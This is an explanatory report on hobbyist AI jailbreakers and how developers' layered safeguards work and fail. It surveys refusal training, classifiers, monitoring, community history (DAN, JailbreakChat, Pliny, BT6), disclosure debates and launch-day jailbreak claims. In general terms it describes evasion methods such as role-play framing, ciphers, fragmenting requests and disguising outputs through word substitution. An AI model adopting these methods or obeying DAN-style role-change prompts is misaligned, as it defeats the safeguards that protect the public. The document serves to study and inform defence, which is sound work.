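# Hobbyist jailbreakers and frontier AI developers

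## What is a jailbreak, and what does it have to get past?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets it to produce output its developer built safeguards to block. Most of the models targeted are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which reply to text from a user. Developers want these models to answer nearly all requests but decline a small set, such as those for help with weapons or malware. Since late 2022, people outside universities and AI companies have taken up jailbreaking as a hobby, and they share methods and boast about their successes on Reddit, Discord and X. The significance of a jailbreak depends on which safeguards it got past and what the model produced.

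### What a jailbreak is not

Jailbreaking is most often confused with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read for someone else, such as a web page, an email or a CV. The model receives the user's request and the planted text as one stream of words, and it may follow the planted instructions as if the user had typed them. Prompt injection usually harms the user, whereas a jailbreaker is a user working against the developer's rules. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection", complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. The two can overlap, since planted text may contain a jailbreak, but developers measure them separately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model, for example, reports separate results for resistance to each.

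Extracting a system prompt is less serious. The system prompt is the text a developer places before a conversation to set the model's role, tone and rules. Getting the model to recite it can make a good screenshot, but it doesn't unlock any dangerous ability. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does not try to prevent it and publishes its own system prompts.

Some developers release open-weight models, which means they publish the weights, the numbers set in training that determine a model's output. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing, without needing a clever prompt, and then run it on a private machine where the developer's other safeguards don't apply. Models that a company runs on its own servers are harder to jailbreak, and most public jailbreaking claims are about these.

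### One request and the layers it meets

Suppose a user asks such a model how to purify a restricted chemical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from Anthropic, gives this as an example of content to block. A current system has several chances to block it, because some safeguards are in the model and others are in the systems around it. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, uses the same division.

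A jailbreak has to get past refusal training, which teaches the model itself to turn down harmful requests. The model can use the whole conversation to decide whether to refuse, but it has also learned to follow instructions. Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide to the subject, describes jailbreaks as exploiting the conflict between those two aims. Some techniques recast the request as fiction or role-play. Others disguise its wording through codes, odd spellings or translation, or start with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several turns. Others pad the prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying.

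By developers' own figures, refusal training has improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and a hobbyist can try many more than twelve in an evening.

Developers therefore add safety classifiers. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model it protects, that scores text for harm and blocks whatever scores too high. An input classifier scores the prompt, and it would probably block our user's plain question about the chemical. It might miss a prompt that does not look like a question about chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic preprint, describes attackers who scattered fragments of a request through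 harmless material and left the model to reassemble it.

An output classifier scores the reply while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off partway. It should catch a plainly worded harmful recipe, however ingenious the prompt. So attackers get the model to disguise the answer too, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocuous words. The reply can then look like nonsense or cooking instructions when read without the prompt that set up the substitution.

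Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that scores the reply together with the prompt. They paid people to attack both designs and counted the serious failures, meaning attacks that drew reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The older pair of separate classifiers had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries, while the joint classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two failures are too few to give a firm rate, but a successor that used less compute had almost the same one, with 5 failures in 569,000 queries. Experts working outside the bounty programme still broke that successor comprehensively, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

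If the answer gets through, the last layer is monitoring accounts afterward. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations, trained staff who review them in context, and loss of access for people who use the tools to plan violence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, then its strongest generally available model, so that it can study jailbreaks and respond to them. Monitoring can connect individually unremarkable requests that a user has spread over many days, but a user who needed only one answer already has it by the time anyone reviews the account.

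| Layer | What it has to go on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The conversation, within the model itself | A reframed request sets instruction-following against refusal |
| Input classifier | The prompt | The harmful request is in pieces or in disguise |
| Output classifier | The reply, as the model writes it | The reply makes sense only alongside the prompt |
| Account monitoring | Patterns across conversations and time | The answer has already gone out |

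Sharma and colleagues compare such a stack to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. In their automated tests on chemical weapons, a model with classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts that the classifiers had not been trained on, while the model alone refused 14%. The layers also help one another, because a disguise thick enough to fool the classifiers makes the task harder for the model. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguising attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. The gap between those two results is worrying because it suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces the model's performance even less.

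### Why a stricter classifier blocks more harmless requests

A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Classifiers produce them because harmful and harmless requests overlap. For example, a toxicology student and a poisoner may ask nearly the same question. The classifier scores each request, and the developer must choose the score at which blocking starts.

In an invented example, a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At a lenient setting, the classifier blocks 80 of the harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. To catch more of the remaining 20, the developer moves to a stricter setting, which blocks 95 of the harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. That is 300 more false positives for each additional harmful request blocked. The classifier still blocks only half of one percent of harmless requests, yet about 98 of every 100 requests it blocks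 are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common.

Better training can improve this trade-off. Sharma and colleagues' system added refusals on 0.38% of ordinary traffic, while Cunningham and colleagues' later system flagged 0.05%. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a similar improvement in a live product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model. It then rewrote the classifier's rules, retrained it, and reported that about 85% fewer questions were diverted.

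Until its classifier is good enough, a developer may prefer to block too much. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) uses the term "safety margin" for the probably harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. A wider margin blocks more harmless material, which makes it easier to get "past the safeguards" without obtaining anything dangerous. Anthropic counts such cases as minor jailbreaks. It has an obvious interest in that label, but it is right that a bypass proves only that the classifier missed something it was set to block. Any harm in the output needs separate proof.

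### Narrow, universal, embarrassing, dangerous

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Sharma and colleagues give "Do Anything Now", a prompt that tells ChatGPT to set its rules aside, as one example of a universal jailbreak.

There is less agreement on how much of a class a technique must unlock to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require reliable, detailed answers to "the vast majority" of queries in a domain. Cunningham and colleagues cite that definition but write only "a majority". The security nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), sets the bar at more than three quarters of harmful requests in a domain. A technique that worked on six questions out of ten would be universal by Cunningham and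 colleagues' standard but not by the other two. When someone announces a universal jailbreak on social media without a list of questions, readers can't tell which standard they mean.

Breadth matters because dangerous projects have many steps. One reply is enough to show that a model will insult its user or write an obscene poem, and anybody can check it at a glance. For a weapon, Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert gains serious help only if the answers are reliable, cover most of the questions that come up, and are specific enough to act on. Suppose a jailbroken model gets each step of a ten-step procedure right 80% of the time. All ten steps will be right in about 11% of attempts, and the novice, who most needs the help, cannot tell which attempts those are.

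A screenshot of an answer that opens with a willing tone and a list of materials is weak evidence of danger. Sharma and colleagues graded answers against lists of the technical details a complete answer should contain, then compared the results with those of a model without safeguards. No participant's report reached half of the unguarded model's detail on all ten questions, although several participants extracted some harmful information.

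A correct and complete answer may still add little if a search engine or a weaker model would have supplied it. Uplift is what an answer adds beyond what existing tools allow. Anthropic's draft severity scale starts from uplift, and so does a rating framework from the Frontier Model Forum, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

### Finding the holes and closing them

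Developers look for jailbreaks before attackers do, and much of the vocabulary for this comes from computer security. Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had government bodies in the United States and Britain, private organisations and its own staff red-team it for thousands of hours in total. A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders for the flaws they report. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to take part in one that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

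In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the developer and delays publication so that the developer can respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, explain that for ordinary software, a coordination centre in the United States has since 1988 taken in reports, arranged fixes among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes are out. They complain that most AI developers exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. Both are researchers who have reported jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave heads FAR.AI.

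Jailbreaks don't fit the software model perfectly, because they are harder to patch than ordinary bugs. One report in Sharma and colleagues' bounty looked like a universal jailbreak, but it came from a programming error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (the word fragments in which models write) after the output classifier had flagged the reply. Engineers can find the faulty code behind a bug like this, correct it, and test that the leak has stopped.

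A true jailbreak works through abilities that the developer wants the model to have, such as playing a role, decoding a cipher or following a long and odd instruction, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. The developer can train the model or a classifier on examples of the technique, but the next attacker can reword it, and training against a wide range of rewordings tends to catch innocent users too. When Anthropic retrained a Fable 5 classifier in June 2026 against one reported technique, the new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Old jailbreaks can also start working again, which is why OpenAI reruns known ones against its new safeguards.

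People disagree about how slow this makes the work. Google has defended leaving jailbreaks out of its disclosure programme by saying that fixes take long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The Fable 5 repair took about two weeks, which shows that a company under pressure can block a known technique quickly. The repair is much weaker evidence that companies can block techniques nobody has reported, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

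## Who are the hobbyist jailbreakers, and how do their communities work?

Hobbyist jailbreakers start out unaffiliated with any university or AI company, though some later get paid to jailbreak. Most use pseudonyms, and joining in takes little more than a chatbot account and the patience to keep rewording a request. Researchers have studied them through interviews and the prompts they post, and a few well-known jailbreakers have described the community to reporters. By these accounts, the community is large, but most people in it contribute once or not at all, and a few regulars refine their techniques for months.

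### How the communities formed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Four days later, Willison (2022), in *A new AI game*, treated getting ideas for crimes out of it as a game. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave that winter. One of them estimated the active scene at "maybe at most like a dozen people on Twitter". They shared odd results in group chats and tried variations on ideas they liked.

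The first technique to become widely known was the "Do Anything Now" prompt, or DAN, which asks ChatGPT to play a character who has broken free of OpenAI's rules. In some versions, the character loses points for refusing. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collects a year's worth of jailbreak prompts. Its earliest copy of DAN was posted on 8 January 2023 to a Reddit forum for sharing prompts. A month later, variants began to appear on other Reddit forums and on Discord, a chat service made up of separate servers that people join through invitation links.

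Reddit soon had a forum dedicated to jailbreaking, r/ChatGPTJailbreak. It gained 12,800 members in its first six months, which put it among the largest 5% of Reddit's forums. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Reddit banned it in December 2025.

JailbreakChat, a website that Alex Albert set up in early 2023, ranked jailbreak prompts by users' votes. This made it better than a forum for finding prompts that still worked, because new forum posts push old ones out of sight. Albert was a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, and Fortune (2023) described him as someone who saw a chatbot's refusal as a puzzle he could solve. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived copies of the site to follow jailbreaks through 2023, and *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, their paper, describes how the site worked. Anyone could upload a prompt, which went on the site after a brief check.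 Logged-in users then voted it up if it worked for them and down if it didn't, and the site listed prompts by upvotes minus downvotes. The prompts were templates with a gap for the request, so visitors could test one by pasting in their own question.

Users could change their votes at any time, but probably few came back to do so after OpenAI patched a prompt, so an old favourite could keep its place on votes from months earlier. A vote also counted the same whether the prompt had produced a rude joke or working malware. Shen and colleagues found only 79 prompts on the site and noted that updates stopped after May 2023.

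BASI PROMPT1NG, a Discord server, has lasted longer. Its founder, an anonymous jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator, told VentureBeat in May 2024 that the server started with "a handful of Twitter friends". They set one another challenges, such as getting custom versions of ChatGPT to leak their system prompts. Pliny described the server's goals as teaching people to jailbreak, advancing research and eventually bringing about a benevolent artificial superintelligence, which is presumably what BASI stands for.

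VentureBeat dates the server to May 2023, but this is probably too early. In the same interview Pliny claimed to have taken up jailbreaking only about nine months before, which would be around August 2023, and OpenAI didn't introduce custom versions of ChatGPT until that November. By December 2025 the server had 40,000 members, according to the notes for Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI* (2025), a podcast episode with Pliny and the server's co-founder, John V. (The notes call the server "Bossy", apparently a mishearing of BASI.)

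| Group | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Active jailbreakers on Twitter, by one member's guess | About a dozen at most | Winter 2022–23 |
| r/ChatGPTJailbreak | 12,800, later 13,500 | 2023 |
| BASI PROMPT1NG | 40,000 | December 2025 |
| BT6, an invited group led by Pliny | 28 | December 2025 |

The larger figures count everyone who joined, and most of those people probably only read. When r/ChatGPTJailbreak had 13,500 members, Shen and colleagues found only 183 accounts that had posted a jailbreak prompt there, or about 1.4% of members. Their software looked for prompts in the forum's standard format, so it will have missed some posters, but most members would still be non-posters unless it missed a great many.

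### Pliny the Liberator and BT6

Pliny is the best-known jailbreaker, largely because of posting jailbreaks within hours of major releases. In the VentureBeat interview, conducted over direct messages on X, Pliny reported never having jailbroken anything before language models, and credited the results to creativity, intuition, practice and broad general knowledge. Pliny also reported earning money from contract work, some of it red teaming. The name honours Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist who sailed towards Vesuvius as it erupted and died there.

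Pliny gives several aims in the interview. Pliny said that being told something is off limits "is a surefire way to light a fire in my belly". Pliny also wants the public to see what models can really do, and wants developers to accept that content filters are mostly wasted effort and deprive users of humour, songs and medical or financial analysis. Pliny added that removing a model's "chains" might make a future conflict between people and sentient AI less likely.

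Yet Pliny also defended jailbreaking as a public service, because it finds dangerous flaws in time for developers to patch them. This is hard to reconcile with Pliny's view that filters are futile, since helping developers fix futile filters achieves little. Pliny also claimed in the same conversation that no developer had fully patched one of these jailbreaks. Pliny's position was more consistent by the time of the podcast. In Latent Space's notes, Pliny and John V dismiss guardrails as "security theater" and say the real security work lies in the systems around a model.

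Pliny publishes prompt templates in a public repository, where both developers and other jailbreakers can read them. Many include a decorative line of symbols as a signature. According to the podcast's notes, this line has entered models' weights and now appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. If confirmed, that would be a striking sign of influence.

In June 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) named Pliny one of eight recipients in a round of grants for open-source AI. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, describe Pliny's work as research into "AI system boundaries and prompt engineering techniques". They stress that the money is a grant and not an investment, but don't give the amount.

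BT6 is the most selective of these groups. Latent Space's notes describe 28 "operators", who joined in two cohorts after the group vetted them for skill and integrity. BT6's undated website gives the number as 27. On the site, the group claims more than 4,000 reported vulnerabilities and work for several unnamed frontier AI labs, but outsiders can't check either claim.

On its website, BT6 also claims over 160 years of combined experience. That comes to about six years per person, longer than ChatGPT has existed, so many members must have learned their trade elsewhere. The site mentions penetration testing (breaking into a client's computer systems to find the weak points) and "bug bounty veterans". BT6 looks more like a small security consultancy that grew out of a hobby than like a hobby club. This may put some strain on its principles. The rule given on the podcast is to turn down work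 if the group can't publish the data, but the website offers prospective clients "Total discretion".

### Who else takes part, and why

To find out who jailbreakers are, Inie and colleagues first approached the people who posted most about breaking language models, then asked each of them to suggest others. They stopped after 28 interviews, when new ones were adding almost nothing. The researchers recorded 1,603 minutes of video and asked participants to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. They then tagged more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and based their account on the patterns they found.

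The 28 interviewees included a penetration tester, an artist, a game designer, several research scientists, a start-up founder and someone who handled inventory at a weed farm. Eight had doctorates, while a few had no degree. Some worked on company red teams or in university laboratories, so not all of them count as hobbyists. Twenty-four were men, but the scene may be less male than the sample, because the researchers approached twelve people who were not men and only four agreed to talk.

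Most participants did their jailbreaking in their own time and for its own sake. One described slipping into "a sort of a trance state of trial and error" and spending an hour or two on something he had not meant to start. Another wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil and the Marvel character Drax but preferred the story that came back, in which the two discussed their feelings and hugged. Participants set themselves targets such as a recipe for methamphetamine, instructions for raising the dead, or a plan to turn the world into paper clips.

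The artists saw the model as a new medium. One participant, who used to perform improv comedy, treated prompting, posting and answering replies as a single performance. Security-minded participants worried about automated hacking and about products that strangers could hijack with a sentence of text. Offensive language drew most of the press coverage but tended to bother them less. One did not want Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to take comfort in thinking he had his models under control.

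Jailbreaking also had plainer rewards. One participant got ChatGPT to produce a joke that reached about 100,000 people on Twitter. Another, asked about his motives, said he wanted somebody to hire him to jailbreak models, and apologised for the "banal answer".

None of the 28 interviewees admitted to wanting to do harm, but this is weak evidence that jailbreakers mean no harm. Inie and colleagues looked for people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they included harmless intent in their definition of the activity. They also acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime on a recorded call. Shen and colleagues mention earlier research that found jailbreak prompts used in underground services built on public models. The operators of those services would not have turned up in a sample like Inie and colleagues'.

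The jailbreakers interviewed worked by hand, and many described their work as magic, with prompts as spells and models as demons, which gave the study its title. One participant thought this language was good for him because it reminded him that he was "messing around with things you don't understand". They borrowed freely from each other and were careful to give credit. When the interviewers praised one man's blog post of examples, he insisted that other people had come up with most of them. Even professionals copied the amateurs. A member of one company's red team started with an academic framework, then dropped it and did "what literally every Twitter user has been doing".

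Few participants kept good records. One scored models in a spreadsheet, but most relied on memory and on notes scattered across several apps, and many said they should be more organised. The community shared its knowledge mostly through screenshots, which show the attempt that worked but not the many that failed, so even an honest jailbreaker may be unable to say how reliable a technique is.

### How a prompt spreads

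Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the tags users had given their own posts. Of these, 509 came from websites, 469 from Discord and 425 from Reddit. Three people then labelled a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed with each other almost perfectly. However, Piet and colleagues later reused the collection, judged its labels inaccurate and reviewed the jailbreaks again by hand, so 1,405 is best read as a rough figure.

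Of the 803 accounts that posted the jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. Another 28 kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine prompts each. The most active account, on Discord, posted 36 over 250 days and moved on quickly from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

To find prompts that were variations of each other, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, then used a standard algorithm to sort the linked prompts into 131 groups. They call these groups "communities", a term from network analysis, but the groups consist of similar prompts rather than people, and one person may have posted in several of them.

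About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. These families typically involved two accounts and faded within 42 days. Larger families involved 24 accounts on average and lasted 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on the prompts that work, which is plausible, though a famous prompt would spread in much the same way even if it didn't work.

A new family of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. This pattern was starting to change by the end of the study. From September 2023, over three quarters of each month's jailbreak prompts came from the websites, and several families that appeared late in the study were found mainly there.

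Some Discord users also slowed the spread on purpose. In comments around one family of prompts, which the researchers named "Anarchy", members asked each other to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, so a developer who watched only Reddit would have been almost five months behind. Jailbreakers thus disagree about Pliny's policy of publishing everything, and those who want a technique to keep working have a reason to reject it.

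The prompts also point to people who want erotic or violent fiction, a group the interviews barely covered. Among the eleven largest families, the two newest appeared only on FlowGPT, a website where users share prompts. The most distinctive words in one included "explicit", "char" (for character) and "write", and in the other "rpg" and "player". FlowGPT's users also wrote jailbreaks for Pygmalion and Mythalion, two models popular for role-play. Shen and colleagues don't interpret the keywords, but they most likely reflect sexual and game-like role-play. People who want a long story use a jailbreak only as a means to keep the model in character for an evening, and they have little use for a single shocking reply.

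Many of these amateur prompts worked very well in 2023. Shen and colleagues tested 55 of them, five from each of the eleven largest families, with questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Five prompts got answers more than 95% of the time from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The questions ranged from malware to political lobbying and legal advice, and models answered many of the milder ones without a jailbreak, so the rates are a better measure of how readily the models complied than of how dangerous their answers were.

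An OpenAI update to ChatGPT in November 2023 pushed about 71% of the prompts below a 10% success rate. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, their success rate rose from 48% to 86%. Hobbyists on forums regularly do roughly the same thing, which helps explain why a crowd of people who each post a slightly different prompt can be a nuisance to a developer.

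Shen and colleagues' data describe ordinary prompt-sharers much better than they describe the people around Pliny. They looked for Discord servers by searching a directory for the word "ChatGPT", and the six they used did not include BASI PROMPT1NG. They also did not collect posts directly from Twitter, where the dozen or so early regulars talked.

For the preprint *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues used software to check Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and the code-sharing site GitHub every hour from January to May 2025. The software kept posts that contained enough of 127 security-related terms, used a language model to judge whether each remaining post described a real weakness, and merged near-duplicates. This left 198 jailbreaks and similar attacks. Of these, 85 (42.9%) came from Discord, 31.3% from Reddit, 18.2% from GitHub and 7.6% from the forums. The breakdown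 does not include X, where the jailbreaker Pliny posts.

The 42.9% is the share of jailbreaks that Gasmi and colleagues' software picked up on Discord, which may not be where they first appeared. Gasmi and colleagues at one point call it Discord's share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but their method can't support that, because they took a single snapshot and left tracking prompts over time to future work. The figure also doesn't show a move towards Discord since 2023. Discord's share was lower in Shen and colleagues' collection, at about a third, but that collection included FlowGPT and similar websites, which Gasmi and colleagues did not monitor.

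They then rewrote each of the 198 items in 71 ways and sent the results to nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Few got through:

| Where the software found it | Success rate | Commonest kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 2.8% | Psychological pressure |
| Reddit | 2.1% | Role-play |
| Security forums | 1.7% | Mixed |
| GitHub | 1.3% | Technical disguise |

The drop from 2023 is enormous, and better safeguards are surely part of the reason, but the test was also harsh. The 71 rewrites included ciphers, translations and imitation computer code, and many of them must have ruined prompts that worked as written. People on Discord usually write a prompt for one model and adjust it until it works, whereas this test ran every prompt on all nine models. The 2.8% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a Discord jailbreak works for the person who wrote it. The differences between platforms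 are statistically significant, but Gasmi and colleagues call them small. Elsewhere they report success rates of 11% to 17% for a set of 22,152 tests, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 2%, so I would not rely on any of the exact figures.

They also scored each item for risk from 0 to 100, and none scored above 47. They conclude that people who find truly dangerous jailbreaks keep them private, in criminal forums or state programmes. That may well be true, but public posts would look the same if nobody had found such jailbreaks.

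## How do they break new models so fast, and what do their claims show?

Jailbreakers are known largely for their speed. Within a day of a model's release, somebody posts screenshots of it giving instructions for making methamphetamine. The speed is real in the best-documented case, but the posts seldom include enough information for an outsider to judge how good the answers were or how often the jailbreak works.

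### The launch-day record

The GPT-4o jailbreak has the clearest timeline. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI launched the model at about 10:30 am Pacific time on 13 May 2024 and that Pliny posted on X at 2:29 pm, about four hours later. The post contained a prompt that anyone could paste into ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat, the prompt got the model to write explicit lyrics and attempt diagnoses from X-ray images until OpenAI patched it.

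Pliny soon released GODMODE GPT, a jailbroken version of GPT-4o made with OpenAI's own tool for building custom chatbots. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* mentions instructions for napalm among the chatbot's outputs. OpenAI removed the chatbot from its website within hours, but that alone would not have fixed the weakness it exploited.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (Gülen, 2025) reported that Pliny broke them "within hours" and posted screenshots of instructions for methamphetamine, Molotov cocktails, malware and the nerve agent VX. The article dates the release to 7 August but reproduces a post from Pliny dated 6 August, so the release must have been earlier and the number of hours is unclear.

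The main worry with these two models was that anyone could download them and train the refusals away, not that someone would find a clever prompt. OpenAI had planned for this by putting the larger model through "worst-case fine-tuning" in biology and cybersecurity, deliberately training it towards harm to see how much an attacker could get. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the models stayed below the company's high-risk thresholds. If they were right, a prompt that unlocks an answer about malware adds little risk. The VX screenshot is harder to dismiss because chemistry was not one of the two fields that Gülen lists, but nobody can tell from it whether the instructions would work.

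For Claude Opus 4.5, the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, linked to a jailbreak by Pliny, but its timing is unclear.

No public jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 seems to have reached the news by early October 2026. The models may be harder to break, reporters may have stopped treating launch-day jailbreaks as news, or the posts may have stayed on X and Discord. The developers' statements don't rule out lesser jailbreaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak", the top band of the company's scale. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, which doesn't mean that nobody can break it.

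| Model and release | Time to first known claim | What the jailbreaker showed | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | About 4 hours | A prompt for explicit lyrics and X-ray diagnosis | VentureBeat reported that it worked, but described no test |
| gpt-oss-120b and 20b, August 2025 | "Within hours" | Screenshots on drugs, incendiaries, a nerve agent and malware | None known |
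| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Unclear | A jailbreak prompt | None known |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | No claim found in the press | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 | No claim found in the press | – | – |

The record is weakest in the last column. The best confirmation so far is that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt and took down GODMODE GPT. The patch suggests that the prompt worked, but it doesn't show that the output was dangerous, because a company might well patch a prompt that produces only crude, harmless text.

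### Why it takes hours

Jailbreakers rarely start from scratch on launch day. According to Gülen, the prompt Pliny used on gpt-oss followed the same approach as earlier ones for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It worked in stages, in which the model first appeared to refuse and then gave the real answer, often with disguised spelling to avoid detection. Pliny said of adapting it, "Took some tweakin!"

Old prompts still work on new models because the new models keep the abilities those prompts exploit, such as playing a role or decoding a cipher, and are usually better at them. When VentureBeat asked how to approach an unfamiliar model, Pliny described checking whether it was open to role-play, how it wrote poems and songs, and whether it could translate or handle encoded text. The jailbreaker learns from each check which family of prompts is worth trying. A developer that reruns old jailbreaks against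 each new model, as OpenAI does, should at least force people to change their prompts.

The model also gives feedback within seconds, and a partial answer or a hesitant refusal suggests what to change next. Someone looking for a flaw in ordinary software may work for days without knowing whether they are close. The systems Pliny named as hardest in 2024 were those that restricted the input, such as voice-only models, and those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot. The importance of feedback may explain why, since wiping the conversation removes both the clue and whatever context the attacker had built up.

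A release also prompts many people to try jailbreaking the model. The developer's testers have had it for weeks, but the people who can use it on its first evening far outnumber them. If a hundred people make 30 attempts each, that is 3,000 attempts, and only one has to succeed for a screenshot to circulate.

### One success in 3,000 attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

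1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p* is 0.1%, the safeguards hold 999 times out of 1,000. With 3,000 attempts, the chance that they hold every time is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the crowd has about a 95% chance of at least one success.

Better safeguards reduce the crowd's chance of success by a smaller proportion than they reduce *p*. Halving *p* lowers that chance only to about 78%, and a tenfold cut lowers it to 26%. To lower it to 5%, the developer would need safeguards that fail about once in 58,000 attempts.

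Real attempts are not independent, though, because people copy each other's prompts and so tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model is vulnerable to some popular family of prompts. If it is vulnerable, each attempt works 2% of the time, and if it isn't, none ever works. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but 3,000 attempts with that family now have only about a 5% chance of producing a success, because they will almost certainly produce one if the model is vulnerable and can't otherwise. On this extreme assumption, a thousand more people trying the same prompt would barely raise the chance of a success, but one person with a new idea could raise it a lot.

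Learning raises the odds instead, because a jailbreaker's fiftieth attempt draws on the previous 49 and so ought to have a better chance than the first. Developers try to lower the odds again. OpenAI trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk. A long run of suspicious requests could therefore make the next one less likely to work. The 95% shows why a low failure rate per attempt is little comfort to a developer when thousands of people are trying different things, but these effects mean it isn't a forecast for any actual launch.

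*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it helps to try many jailbreak methods. It tested 37 of them on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, and scored the answers from 0 (useless) to 1 (specific and convincing). No single method averaged more than 0.74 on any of the models. Keeping only the best answer to each question from all 37 methods raised the average to between 0.95 and 0.99.

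That result somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve. Taking the highest of 37 scores favours answers that the grader mistakenly scored too high, and a real attacker has to work out which of the 37 answers is the good one. An expert could probably do that, but a novice would struggle.

### What a screenshot leaves open

At best, a screenshot shows that a model replied. It takes separate evidence to show that the reply was accurate, that the method would work again, or that it would work on other forbidden questions, though readers tend to assume all three.

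SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic found some outputs a researcher had attributed to Fable 5 did not come from that model. This could be an honest mistake, because Anthropic's service has diverted some questions to a weaker model. A good claim therefore includes the full conversation, the date, and the exact model and settings.

A jailbreaker has to count failures to show that a method is repeatable. If a method works only 37% of the time, about one in 20 people who try it three times will succeed every time, so with dozens of people testing prompts, somebody will have such a streak. The number of successes in fifty fresh attempts would be much better evidence, especially if a second person ran them from another account.

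To show that a jailbreak is universal, a tester has to try it on a list of questions fixed before the test. The gpt-oss screenshots covered four very different subjects, which is some evidence of universality, but one question on each doesn't show that the method unlocks most questions on any of them. By contrast, when the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, experts' jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

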